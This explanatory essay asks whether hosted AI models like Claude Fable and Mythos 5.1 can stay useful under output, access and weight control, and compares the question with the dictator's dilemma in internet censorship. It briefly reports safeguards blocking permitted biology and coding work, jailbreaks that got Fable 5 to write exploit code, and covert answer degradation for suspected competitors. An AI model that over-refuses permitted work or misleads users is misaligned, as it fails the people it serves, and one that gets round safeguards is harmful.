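# Whether developers can keep powerful AI models broadly useful while controlling their outputs and access

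## What developers control, and what it means for a model to stay useful

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, such as an essay, a translation, a piece of software or a plan for an experiment. A few companies build the most capable models. Most of them keep the models on servers they control, sell access and forbid some uses. People disagree about whether a company can maintain these restrictions without making its model much less useful. The dictator's dilemma, an old argument about information technology, implies that it cannot, because tight control removes much of a technology's value and letting the technology spread means losing control of it.

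In September 2026, the American company Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the release, describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Anyone may buy access to Fable, which has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. A vetted virologist using Mythos and a member of the public using Fable can therefore ask the same underlying model the same question and get help of very different quality. Whether Anthropic has kept a broadly useful model under control depends on what "control" and "useful" mean, and each word can mean several things.

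### Weights and hosted models

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. To run the model, a program splits text into small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It turns the pieces into numbers, combines these with the weights by multiplying and adding in a fixed order, and calculates a probability for every piece that might come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

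Before training, the weights have random values and the output is gibberish. The developer's computers then run the program over an enormous body of text, compare each guess with the piece of text that came next, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. In a later phase called post-training, the developer uses example answers and scores to adjust the same weights further, until the program behaves like an assistant instead of just continuing whatever text it receives.

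Training produces a file that people can copy like any other. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or alter it by training it further. If the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is called open-weight.

Fable is a hosted model, meaning that it runs on servers its developer controls or contracts for, and users send it requests without holding the weights. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), for example, sells Fable 5.1 to its own customers. The user's app sends each request with a credential that identifies the account. The server checks the account, places the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) before the user's message, runs the model and sends back text. The user sees only the request and the reply.

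### Where a developer can intervene

Developers can first control a model's outputs during training. Anthropic filters its models' training data, trains them towards a written set of values and trains them to decline dangerous requests. These trained behaviors are stored in the model's weights, so every copy has them, but anyone who holds a copy can try to train them away. During development, Anthropic also makes what it calls a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which suggests that refusals can be separated from the model's underlying ability.

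A developer can shape a running model's answers without changing its weights. The mildest tool is the system prompt. In a prompt for Claude that the software writer Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Anthropic told the model how to handle questions about a politically awkward event, the suspension of two Anthropic models in June. Claude was to confirm that the suspension happened, give a fair account and share no personal opinion. A stronger tool is the safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. Anthropic uses a two-stage check for cybersecurity on Fable 5.1. First, a small detector called a "probe" screens all traffic using the intermediate numbers the model computes, and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines its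 result with the probe's to decide whether to block. After a block, the user still gets a reply on most interfaces, but from an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards depend on the model running on a server where Anthropic controls what else runs, because someone with a private copy of the weights could leave the classifiers out.

A developer can also turn a customer away, close an account after misuse, or apply different settings to different customers, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. It can keep records too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its strongest models so that it could detect attacks spread across many requests. By September it was letting eligible customers use the successor, Fable 5.1, with no data stored, according to Newsbricks' *Anthropic Launches Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1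 Models*.

Developers also control who can get a model's weights. *Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, lays out the options on a scale. At one end, only a select group may even know that the model exists, and at the other, the public can download every part of it. Hosted access and downloads for approved people lie in between. A developer can easily make a model more open, but reversing that is close to impossible. Meta gave out the weights of its language model LLaMA case by case, to academic researchers and others. A week later somebody had leaked them onto a public file-sharing network, and Meta had no way to withdraw them. By contrast, Anthropic moved to withdraw Fable 5 from every customer on the same day that a government order arrived, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

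"Control" can mean three things. Output control means deciding what a model will say or do for those who have access. Access control means deciding who may use it, for what, and at which level of capability. Weight control means deciding who has a copy of the model's weights. Developers usually combine them, but one can exist without the others. For example, a company may guard its weights closely but let the model say nearly anything, or it may publish the weights of a model it has trained to refuse many requests.

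They also differ in whether the developer can repair a failure. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards, the developer of a hosted model can fix the weakness for all users at once. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after one such finding in June, the company trained a new classifier that, by its own figure, blocks that one technique in over 99% of cases. A developer whose weights are stolen can't repair the stolen copies, and also loses output control and access control over them.

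### Three kinds of usefulness

A model may be broadly useful in the sense that many people can use it, or in the sense that it helps with many kinds of task. A spelling checker is broadly useful only in the first sense, since it has many users but one task. A model may also be useful because people are free to build things with it that its developer did not foresee. Seger and colleagues draw related distinctions between spreading the use of AI, spreading its development, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about it. They quote Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said that people at technology companies "can't possibly imagine" all the valuable things one could do with AI, and that hundreds of millions or billions of others should therefore be able to use it.

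A hosted model gives outsiders part of this freedom. Customers can write their own software around it, within the developer's rules, but they cannot examine the model's internals or retrain it as they please. Some people care most about being able to do those things. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the company's decision to let anyone download and modify its image generator by arguing that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam.

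A restriction can leave a model useful to most users but make it less useful for some tasks. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and reported, from early data, that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model, even though it had set most requests about biology and chemistry to fall back. Both can be true because few sessions concern biology, which also makes an average over all sessions a poor measure of how useful the model is to a microbiologist. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought the release justified on the whole but called the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad.

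Safeguards can also lower a model's performance on work that nobody meant to restrict. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks carried out by a program, Newsbricks gives a score of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, although the two have the same weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post by a developer who blogs as paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic attributed the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards that had activated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is a modest gap on one test, and Fable 5.1 still scored far above the older Fable 5, which was also restricted and scored 42.0%. But the gap is a direct measurement of the safeguards' effect, because nothing else differs between the two models.

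By contrast, few users have access to Mythos 5.1, but they can use it for a wider range of work than Fable's users can. A hospital's security staff who have not been vetted cannot use it directly, even for harmless work. They may still get a narrow part of its ability through another product. Anthropic offers all its large business customers a tool that uses Mythos to scan their code for weaknesses and suggest repairs.

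Freedom to build suffered in a less visible way. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Fable 5 was covertly made less useful when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier AI. The measure triggered no fallback, and Anthropic did not notify the user. The number of customers and the range of everyday tasks stayed the same, but people doing AI research with the model could not tell whether a poor answer reflected a real limit of the model or a deliberate one. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, protests against this. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had replaced the silent method with a classifier like those for other fields. The newsletter's writer credited the company for changing it quickly but held that this did not fully restore trust. thezvi granted that Anthropic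 has legitimate reasons to stop others from using its best models to develop their own frontier models. The two writers are partly arguing about different things, since Interconnects objects to the secrecy and thezvi is discussing the restriction itself.

### Who does the controlling

Developers have set most of the restrictions so far themselves. Anthropic, for example, chose to have its classifiers block some requests that it knows are probably benign, because a wide "safety margin" lowers the chance of missing a harmful one. It says that it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. When harmless requests are blocked, customers complain or go to a competitor, which gives the developer a continuing reason to narrow its restrictions. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 did at launch.

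Developers don't always decide who can use their models. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Although the order covered only foreign nationals, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users and did not restore general access until 1 July.

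The episode changed output control as well as access. According to Anthropic, the government's concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic maintained that many weaker models could find the same flaws. It still worked with the government on the new classifier, and conceded that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The officials who pressed for the restriction did not bear its commercial cost, and people in that position may well accept a greater loss of usefulness.

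The remaining possibility is that a state owns the model. It would hold the weights and run the servers, or hire someone to run them, so its orders would not have to go through a company that wants satisfied customers or might publicly disagree. State funding alone does not create this situation. Seger and colleagues recount that the French government funded the language model BLOOM, but the startup Hugging Face coordinated the project and a coalition of more than 1,000 volunteers around the world developed the model.

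### Two opposed answers

On one view, a developer cannot keep a model both broadly useful and under control, because the same knowledge helps people defend a computer network and attack it. Any rule strict enough to stop attackers would also block legitimate work that nobody foresaw. On the same view, others will get comparable models anyway through rivals, leaks and imitation, so a developer that restricts its own model would lose customers without preventing the harm.

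On the other view, a developer can keep a model broadly useful while controlling it. Hosting the model lets the developer serve hundreds of millions of people, check every request, and withhold only a narrow range of answers from users it has not vetted. Control may even widen use, since, as thezvi argued about Fable, the general public's realistic alternative to a restricted strong model was a weaker model, not the unrestricted one.

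## The dictator's dilemma and how it fared with the internet

An American secretary of state applied the reasoning behind the dictator's dilemma to computers in the Soviet bloc, and researchers later extended it to the internet. Authoritarian governments have had the internet for about three decades, and their experience is a test of that reasoning.

### From photocopiers to cat pictures

In *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, a 1986 address in Paris, George Shultz argued that communist leaders had two reasons to fear information technology. Computers and satellites could weaken their control over what people read, watched and hoped for. In most of these countries, he said, officials already kept photocopiers locked up. The leaders also feared that they could not compete in developing the technology. Shultz thought they were right to worry, because important scientific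 ideas would come from collecting and working through large databases. He concluded that such regimes faced an "agonizing choice" between opening their societies and falling further behind the West. He named China, which was then reforming its economy, as a test of whether a closed society could open.

Shultz was also arguing for free trade in information services, and he acknowledged that critics saw this as self-interested, since American companies stood to profit. His evidence that freedom produces innovation was mostly American inventions and business statistics.

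Christopher Kedzie, a doctoral fellow at the American research institute RAND, looked for a statistical link between computer networks and political freedom in *Democracy and Network Interconnectivity* (1995). He compared countries' democracy ratings from Freedom House with the prevalence of networks that exchanged email. He claimed that this "interconnectivity" predicted democracy better than any of democracy's traditional correlates, according to Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet. In his dissertation, whose title includes the phrase "emergent dictator's dilemma", he suggested that the correlation might offer new ways to promote democracy (quoted in gotze.eu's *The Emergent Dictator's Dilemma*, 2001).

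Networks may help people win democracy, but the correlation could also arise because undemocratic governments hold networks back. In *Weighing the Scales*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner cites later research that supports the second explanation. Richard Beilock and Daniela Dimitrova found that countries with weaker civil liberties used the internet significantly less, even after they allowed for economic development. Helen Milner found that democracies had more internet users per head, other things being equal. If dictators were keeping their countries offline, Kedzie's figures are weak evidence of what happens to a dictator who lets the internet in.

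*The Cute Cat Theory Talk at ETech* (Zuckerman, 2008) describes what happens when a government lets the internet in and then tries to block part of it. Zuckerman had worked at Tripod, an early company that hosted people's web pages. In late 1996 its staff noticed heavy traffic from Malaysia and discovered that they were hosting much of the country's political opposition. He came to think that any tool that let ordinary people share cat pictures would also work for activists, and that the cat pictures would protect the activists, because a government that blocks a whole site to silence a few dissidents also takes away everyone else's entertainment.

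Zuckerman's main example was Tunisia. An activist who called himself Astrubal used plane-spotters' photographs to show that the president's jet travelled far more often than the president did. He and a fellow activist posted the resulting video on DailyMotion, a popular video site, and the government soon blocked the entire site. Tunisians with no interest in politics learned that their government feared a video. They also had a reason to learn how to use a proxy, a relay that hides which site someone is visiting, and Zuckerman considered this a first step towards becoming a dissident. In Bahrain, an anonymous activist circulated satellite images that showed how much land the royal family had reserved for its palaces. The authorities blocked Google Maps, but soon lifted the block after bloggers protested.

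Governments used such crude methods partly because the precise ones were difficult. To block keywords, a censor has to inspect every packet that crosses the network, which Zuckerman thought prohibitively expensive for a whole country. Blocking a single page's address works poorly because people can easily repost the content at another. A censor can tamper with the directory that translates site names into numerical addresses, but skilled users then switch to a different directory. Most repressive governments therefore blocked the server's numerical address, which cuts off everything the server hosts. MIT Technology Review's *Internet Arms Race* describes how Turkish censors had internet providers block all of YouTube because of one video critical of Atatürk, the country's founder.

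Drezner offered an explanation for why free communication might threaten even a regime that looks secure. Suppose that most people dislike the ruler, but each obeys because everyone else does. Economists call it an information cascade when people copy others regardless of what they privately believe. A little public information about what others really think can reverse the cascade, so a repressive country may seem calm for years and then suddenly face mass protests. Easier communication makes such reversals more likely.

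He thought totalitarian governments could keep the internet out or cripple it, and democracies did not need to silence their critics. The dilemma applied to the many authoritarian states in between, which wanted the internet's economic benefits. They would have to accept a greater risk of revolt or pay for repression, which he expected to become more expensive in the long term.

One of Drezner's doctoral students objected in iRevolutions' *Weighing the Scales* that spontaneous protests seldom achieve their aims. Successful movements have usually planned carefully, so an unprepared opposition gains little from a sudden opening. If that is right, the threat from free communication depends heavily on how well organised the ruler's opponents already are.

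### The four premises

Put together, these writers' claims make an argument with four premises:

1. The technology brings large benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress.
2. Those benefits need free use, because people create much of the value by doing things that no official approved in advance.
3. Free use threatens the ruler's control, since people can use the same tools to criticise the ruler and organise against him.
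4. Restrictions cannot separate good use from bad, so a measure that stops the threatening uses also stops the valuable ones.

A ruler must therefore either restrict the technology and lose its benefits, or permit it and lose control. This argument is often paired with the decentralisation premise, which is that a technology is useful only if many people have copies of it or can use it freely.

The argument depends on the claim that restrictions cannot separate good use from bad. A ruler may agree with Shultz that information technology makes a country rich, and with Drezner that it helps protesters, but he faces no dilemma if his censors can remove the calls to protest and leave everything else alone. Free use then requires freedom only in the activities that produce the benefits.

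### Wintrobe's dilemma

Political scientists also use "dictator's dilemma" for a different problem, which Ronald Wintrobe described in 1998 and which does not depend on technology. Repression makes people afraid to say what they think, so a ruler who represses more knows less about who opposes him and may be less secure. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, give the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist leader. In late 1989 he spoke from a balcony to a crowd that party officials had assembled. He expected support, but the crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

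To find out whether repression always has this effect, Gehlbach and colleagues built a mathematical model with two players, a ruler and an opposition. Neither player knows whether the ruler is popular, but both start with the same estimate, *p*, of the chance that he is. Both then see a public signal, such as an opinion poll. A popular ruler always appears popular in it, while an unpopular ruler appears popular with probability *q*, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend to support him.

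The ruler next decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising guarantees his survival but has a cost, which is lower in a more repressive state because the forces are already on its payroll. The opposition then decides whether to challenge him, at a cost *k*. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised. Holding power is worth 1 to either player.

If the signal is bad, both players know that the ruler is unpopular, and he mobilises. If the signal is good, the chance that he really is popular is

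*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

A larger *q* makes this number smaller, so apparent support is weaker evidence of real support in a more repressive state. The opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilised if the chance that he is unpopular exceeds *k*. The following table shows the case of a good signal with *p* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.25. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

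| Regime | Chance that an unpopular ruler appears popular (*q*) | Chance that an apparently popular ruler is popular | Ruler's payoff if he mobilises | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly repressive | 0.2 | 77% | 0.1 | The opposition believes the signal and does not challenge, so the ruler has no need to mobilise |
| Moderately repressive | 0.5 | 57% | 0.4 | The ruler takes his chances without mobilising, the opposition challenges, and he survives 57% of the time |
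| Very repressive | 0.9 | 43% | 0.8 | The ruler mobilises and survives, though he may have had nothing to fear |

Repression therefore makes the ruler less safe only at some levels. The ruler of a very repressive state knows the least about public opinion, but he can easily protect himself against what he doesn't know. The ruler of a moderately repressive state is the one who can suffer Ceaușescu's fate, because mobilising is difficult enough that he prefers to believe the public's displays of support.

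Gehlbach and colleagues then let the ruler hold a partly rigged election. Rigging every result would persuade nobody, so the ruler does best by faking victory as often as he can while the opposition still believes a win. With the numbers for the moderately repressive state, he would rig the election so that he wins 44% of the time when he is unpopular. This would raise his overall chance of surviving without mobilising from 57% to 76%. Being able to hold such elections can lead a ruler to choose more repression or less, depending on how easily he can build a repressive state.

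Wintrobe's dilemma is that repression keeps a ruler from knowing what his subjects think, whereas the dilemma about technology is that restricting it deprives him of its benefits. Heavy internet use can even ease Wintrobe's dilemma, because people reveal their opinions and friendships online. Drezner reports that the authorities in Belarus monitored the social network LiveJournal and were able to end protesters' use of flash mobs in 2006. The Iranian government likewise used Facebook and Twitter to identify the leaders of the 2009 protests.

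### When a restriction is worth its cost

A simple payoff model, again purely illustrative, shows when the dilemma about technology binds. Let *V* be the benefit that a ruler gets from a technology when people use it freely, and *H* the harm that free use does to him. A restriction destroys a share *s* of the benefit and stops a share *e* of the harm. The ruler's payoff is

*V*(1 − *s*) − *H*(1 − *e*).

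Let *V* be 100 and *H* be 30. If the ruler leaves the technology open, he gets 100 − 30 = 70. Suppose a blunt restriction, like Tunisia's block on DailyMotion, would stop 80% of the harm but destroy 60% of the benefit. He would get 40 − 6 = 34, so he would do better to leave the technology open. If his censors could stop the same 80% of the harm while destroying only 2% of the benefit, he would get 98 − 6 = 92, which is better than leaving it open.

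The two restrictions stop equal amounts of harm and differ only in selectivity, the amount of unwanted use a restriction stops per unit of wanted use it destroys. One way to measure selectivity is the ratio *e*/*s*, which is about 1.3 for the blunt restriction and 40 for the selective one. A restriction is better than openness when the harm it prevents, *eH*, is greater than the benefit it destroys, *sV*, or equivalently when *e*/*s* is greater than *V*/*H*. Here *V*/*H* is about 3.3, so the selective restriction easily meets this condition and the blunt one does not.

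A ruler who fears the technology more will accept a blunter restriction:

| Policy | Payoff if *H* = 30 | Payoff if *H* = 100 | Payoff if *H* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 70 | 0 | −100 |
| Blunt restriction (*s* = 0.6, *e* = 0.8) | 34 | 20 | 0 |
| Selective restriction (*s* = 0.02, *e* = 0.8) | 92 | 78 | 58 |
| Total ban (*s* = 1, *e* = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once *H* exceeds 75, even the blunt restriction is better for the ruler than openness. Above 200, a ruler with only blunt tools would rather ban the technology altogether. So if a government keeps a popular website blocked, that doesn't prove it loses little by doing so. The government may know that it is giving up a great deal and still prefer that to the risk of losing power.

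Rulers also differ in how much they stand to gain from a free flow of information. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found in 2009 that oil-rich autocracies repress their media more. In *Exploring Variation in Informational Freedom Among Autocracies*, an undergraduate thesis using data from 1992 to 2017, Louie (2023) found that income from other natural resources also goes with less media freedom. Both results fit the model if rulers with income from oil or minerals have less need of what a free flow of information produces. But both concern the media in general rather than the internet in particular, and a correlation cannot show why rulers restricted the media.

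The model treats the choice as a single event, although the costs of censorship may build up over decades. It also assumes that a restriction always reduces the harm, whereas Zuckerman's examples suggest that a clumsy one can turn bystanders into opponents. In *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, Jaclyn Kerr (2023) warns about models of this kind more broadly, because governments do not always decide as a single rational person would and often continue old policies or copy their neighbours.

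### What authoritarian governments did with the internet

*Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas, 2003) is an early comparison of internet use in China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Kalathil and Boas examined how four groups used the internet in each country: the public and its organisations, the state, businesses, and campaigners and emigrants abroad. They asked whether each kind of use challenged or strengthened the regime. They drew partly on interviews conducted in the country for China and Cuba, and relied on published material for the other six.

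They concluded that the internet was not necessarily a threat to authoritarian rule. Some uses challenged governments, but others helped them, such as online services that pleased citizens by making the state work better. China and Cuba had taken opposite approaches. The Cuban government treated the internet as a scarce resource and encouraged most citizens to use a national network with approved content. China let the market spread access quickly and relied on filtering, monitoring, punishment and self-censorship to contain the political effects. In the payoff model, Cuba gave up most of the benefit, while China tried to keep *s* small.

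Kalathil and Boas examined only regimes that were still in power. They left out cases such as Indonesia, where students had used email to coordinate protests that contributed to the fall of President Suharto in 1998, because they did not want to choose cases based on anecdotes and few people in those countries had been online at the time. But a study that excludes fallen regimes cannot show how often the internet helps to bring one down. They limited their conclusion to the short and medium term, and warned that China's policy of spreading access might make its government more vulnerable later.

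*Paving the Road to Democracy or Unleashing Big Brother?* (Rød 2015) reports that by 2015 almost half of China's 1.3 billion people were online and the Communist Party remained in power. The Arab uprisings of 2011 drove out the presidents of Tunisia and, a few weeks later, Egypt, although the two countries had differed in how much they restricted the internet. Drezner had listed Tunisia among the countries that restricted it successfully, while Egypt had placed no real restrictions on it when Kalathil and Boas studied the country.

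In the 1990s Singapore showed that a government could restrict the internet by subject. It wanted foreign companies to invest in information technology, so it left business use alone. Drezner reports that a 1996 law required political parties, religious organisations and anyone whose web page discussed politics or religion to register with the broadcasting authority. Many East Asian governments followed this approach. In 2002 China persuaded more than 300 internet providers and portals, including Yahoo, to sign a pledge not to spread material that might endanger state security or social stability. Drezner judged that such states had so far controlled political content without sacrificing the internet's commercial uses, though he expected the choice between the two to get harder.

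### How Chinese censors became selective

China also found a way to censor political speech without stopping people from sharing pictures of cats. Zuckerman noticed that the government blocked foreign services but allowed Chinese companies to build their own sites for videos, photographs and blogs. These sites were in Chinese and suited most Chinese users better than the foreign ones, so someone who wanted to post a picture of a cat could do so easily and had no reason to learn about proxies. The companies did the censoring themselves. Their managers reportedly met officials every week to hear which keywords to block, so the rules could change quickly. Microsoft's Chinese blogging service also censored its users, and would not let the researcher Rebecca MacKinnon put "democracy" or "human rights" in the title of her blog.

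This arrangement worked because the company running a site can see each post and delete it separately. A censor at the border sees only traffic going to a foreign server, and often has to block the whole server or let everything through. The arrangement also needs companies that can replace the foreign services, and Zuckerman doubted that a country like Ethiopia could manage it. Some bloggers still evaded the censorship. When censors blocked "harmonised", slang for "censored", bloggers wrote "river crab", which sounds similar in Chinese.

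Later research found that the censors were making even finer distinctions. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) reviews studies that Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published in 2013 and 2014. The studies found that Chinese censors concentrated on posts that could lead to collective action, such as a protest, rather than removing every criticism of the government. The central government could use the remaining criticism to learn about problems that local officials preferred to hide.

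This is strong evidence against the premise that restrictions cannot separate good use from bad. The censors distinguished complaining from organising, which is much harder than telling politics from cat pictures. Tolerating complaints also reduced Wintrobe's problem, because the government could still find out what angered people. But this took a great deal of labour. Thousands of party and police workers did most of the censorship in King and his co-authors' study by hand, though Karpa and colleagues report that software has since taken over part of the work. The distinction also depends on what the government fears. If officials came to see complaints themselves as dangerous, they would have to remove much more and would lose the information that complaints contain.

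Roberts's 2018 book, which Karpa and colleagues use as their framework, sorts methods of censorship by how they affect the user. Fear deters people with the threat of punishment. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or harder to reach, for example when a search engine leaves out certain results. Flooding buries unwelcome information under other material. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to change the subject and rarely to argue with critics.

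Friction can be an effective form of control even though a determined person can usually get round it. Most people are not determined, and many never notice that anything is missing. The government does not need to stop every reader of a forbidden article if too few people reach it to matter politically. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Timothy Wu argued, in a passage that Drezner quotes, that governments can regulate online activity by raising its cost, "even if the regulation is imperfect."

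More visible methods can backfire. Jailed Saudi activists criticised the government less after their release, so fear worked on them. But their arrests also led more people to search for their names online, and their followers became more hostile to the government. China's blocking of Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests also backfired. Users turned to virtual private networks, which carry traffic past the block through an encrypted connection. According to a study by Hobbs and Roberts that Karpa and colleagues cite, these users then came across politically sensitive material on other blocked sites. Zuckerman's theory predicts this result when a government blocks something that apolitical people enjoy.

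### Whether the cost was real but slow

Defenders of the dilemma can reply that censorship has harmed China in ways that are hard to see. Karpa and colleagues describe censorship as a tax on information. One of them interviewed foreign investors in Shanghai in 2016, and nearly all said that censorship and slow connections made their work significantly harder. In 2013 Peking University reportedly charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the domestic internet and $14.50 for access to the internet outside China. Chinese officials have also pressed Western publishers to hide critical articles in social science journals. A Chinese scholar who searches only the domestic internet will not learn that these articles exist, and so cannot complain about missing them.

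None of this evidence measures the total harm from censorship. The interviews show that censorship annoyed investors, but not how much investment China lost. University fees are a small expense for a large economy. Karpa and colleagues also rely on Murray and others' study of a natural experiment in genetics, in which reduced access to research led to less innovation and less varied results. The study supports the general idea that restricting information harms science, but it is less direct evidence about political censorship, because a geneticist may lose little when censors remove an article about Chinese politics.

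Karpa and colleagues also compared countries' AI publications and found that in 2020 China already published more than the United States in total, but was only about level with Germany or Britain in a set of leading journals. We can't tell from one year's gap how much censorship contributed, since funding, experience and language also affect where researchers publish. Some of the harm Karpa and colleagues describe comes from other political controls. Officials often fund loyal scholars over better ones, and they could keep doing so with an uncensored internet.

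Tight control may also have benefits. An authoritarian state that watches its citizens collects large amounts of data, which it can give to domestic companies to train AI systems. Karpa and colleagues think this could offset the damage to innovation in some fields, though they add that the advantage is uneven. Security services gladly share data for surveillance technology, but local governments fear getting into trouble for sharing data, so researchers in fields such as robotics and self-driving cars often have less of it than their Western counterparts.

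A cost that builds slowly can still become large. If censorship reduced a country's annual growth from 5% to 4.5%, the economy would be about half a percent smaller after one year than it would otherwise have been, which officials could easily blame on a bad harvest or weak exports. After thirty years it would be about 13% smaller. Nobody can observe the richer country that would have existed without censorship, so the ruler feels little pressure and the defenders of the dilemma have little proof. This makes their reply plausible but also hard to refute, since they can always say that the harm has yet to appear.

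Governments themselves seem to have become more willing to accept the drawbacks of controlling the internet. According to Kerr, many had at first left it freer than their newspapers and television because they wanted growth, foreign investment and a good reputation abroad. Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, toured Silicon Valley in 2010, but four years later his successor, Vladimir Putin, called the internet a "CIA project". The protests of the early 2010s had convinced many rulers that the internet threatened their survival. Meanwhile, better censorship and surveillance systems had become affordable, and using them did less diplomatic damage because governments no longer agreed so widely on internet freedom.

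In the payoff model, the protests raised *H*, while better tools raised *e* or lowered *s*. Either change makes restriction more attractive, so we cannot tell from the tightening alone how much benefit these governments gave up. The tightening is still evidence against the expectation that economic need would force them to open up. A ruler who loses a little growth each year can put off the choice Shultz described for longer than he expects to be in power.

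## Whether the dilemma depends on decentralised technology

Internet censors have to control a network that has no centre. *From Gutenberg to Google* (Wheeler, 2018) traces its design to a memorandum Paul Baran published at RAND in 1964. Baran drew three kinds of network: centralised, with every station connected to one hub; decentralised, with several hubs; and distributed, with stations connected only to their neighbours. If someone destroys or blocks a station in a distributed network, messages can take another route. The internet's designers built on this idea and moved functions from central points towards the network's edge.

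A hosted model is controlled centrally, which is why Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable at once in June 2026. The dictator's dilemma may not apply to such a model if the dilemma relies on the decentralisation premise, that a technology is useful only if many people have copies of it or can use it freely.

### Why people associated dispersed technology with freedom

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool argued in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983) that freedom benefits when the means of communication are dispersed and easy to obtain, as printing presses and small computers are. He thought central control was more likely when they are concentrated and scarce, as the great broadcasting networks were. Pool expected computer networks to be dispersed. *Ithiel de Sola Pool’s “Technologies of Freedom” Turns 30* (2013) quotes his prediction that separate organisations would own the satellite,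 microwave and local carriers, which would connect to form "a network of networks". Pool also proposed rules to keep such networks open. For example, the companies that carried messages should not concern themselves with what people used the circuits for.

People expected such networks to bring freedom partly because of their low cost. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama, whom Miller quotes in *Francis Fukuyama on the democratic power of IT*, said that newer information technologies spread power because they "don't reward economies of scale". *Liberation Technology* (Diamond, 2010) gives an example from Malaysia, where the ruling coalition dominated print and broadcasting. In 1999 two journalists started an online newspaper, Malaysiakini, with about $9,000 of their own money, a tiny fraction of what a printed paper would have cost. By July 2008 it was the country's most visited news site.

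Cheap and dispersed technology does not guarantee this result. Diamond himself points out that the printing press, which helped to bring about the Reformation, also helped centralised states to grow. Neuman expected the new electronic media to let people address one another directly, as they had before mass newspapers and television. But after a five-year study with American media companies, he concluded in *The Future of the Mass Audience* (1991) that audiences would fragment only modestly, because producing and promoting popular material is much cheaper per person when the audience is large. Most people may therefore still read and watch the same few things even when anyone is free to publish.

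The law can also matter more than the technology. American courts let the government require broadcasters, but not newspapers, to give critics a right of reply, reasoning that radio frequencies were scarce. Pool feared that print would receive only broadcasting's weaker protection once it moved onto electronic networks. Robinson (1984), in *Book Review*, agreed with him that regulatory policy, more than physics, had made frequencies scarce. But Robinson, a law professor who had helped to regulate broadcasting, thought the alarm excessive, since courts had strengthened press freedom during the decades when television matured. Courts can therefore protect speech even while a few companies dominate broadcasting.

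The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain applied a similar idea to machines. He calls a technology generative if it can produce unanticipated changes through unfiltered contributions from many kinds of people. Zuckerman (2006) writes in *Zittrain gets me thinking about generativity and aggregation* that such a technology must make hard tasks possible, serve many purposes, be easy to master and be open to a broad audience. Zittrain told Lian Chikako Chang in an interview that his favourite example was the Apple II, a personal computer on which people could run any software without consulting Apple. In 1979, two people outside Apple wrote VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, for the Apple II, and many businesses bought the computer to use the program.

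Zittrain contrasted such machines with "tethered appliances", which stay connected to their maker and which only the maker or its partners can easily modify. The summary of his book *The Future of the Internet* lists iPods, iPhones, Xboxes and TiVos, and mentions car navigation systems that their operators reconfigured to eavesdrop on the people inside when police demanded it. In *The Generative Internet* (2006), he warned that people would come to prefer stability, because the openness that let strangers add useful software to a computer also let them add harmful software. He did not expect governments to force tethered appliances on the public.

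A hosted model is tethered more tightly than any iPhone because its users don't hold a copy, but they may still think of uses that its developer didn't. The Internet Governance Project's *Zittrain’s Future of the Internet Reviewed* (2008) argued against Zittrain that human minds are generative and tools are not, so generativity is an outcome and cannot be designed into a system. On that view, how much invention a technology permits depends on what its users are able to do, not just on whether its maker still has access to it.

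### Possession, production and use

Possession, production and use of a technology can each be decentralised. Possession is decentralised if many people hold working copies. Production is decentralised if many people or organisations can make the technology or a substitute for it. Use is decentralised if people can apply the technology to purposes of their own that its makers did not foresee.

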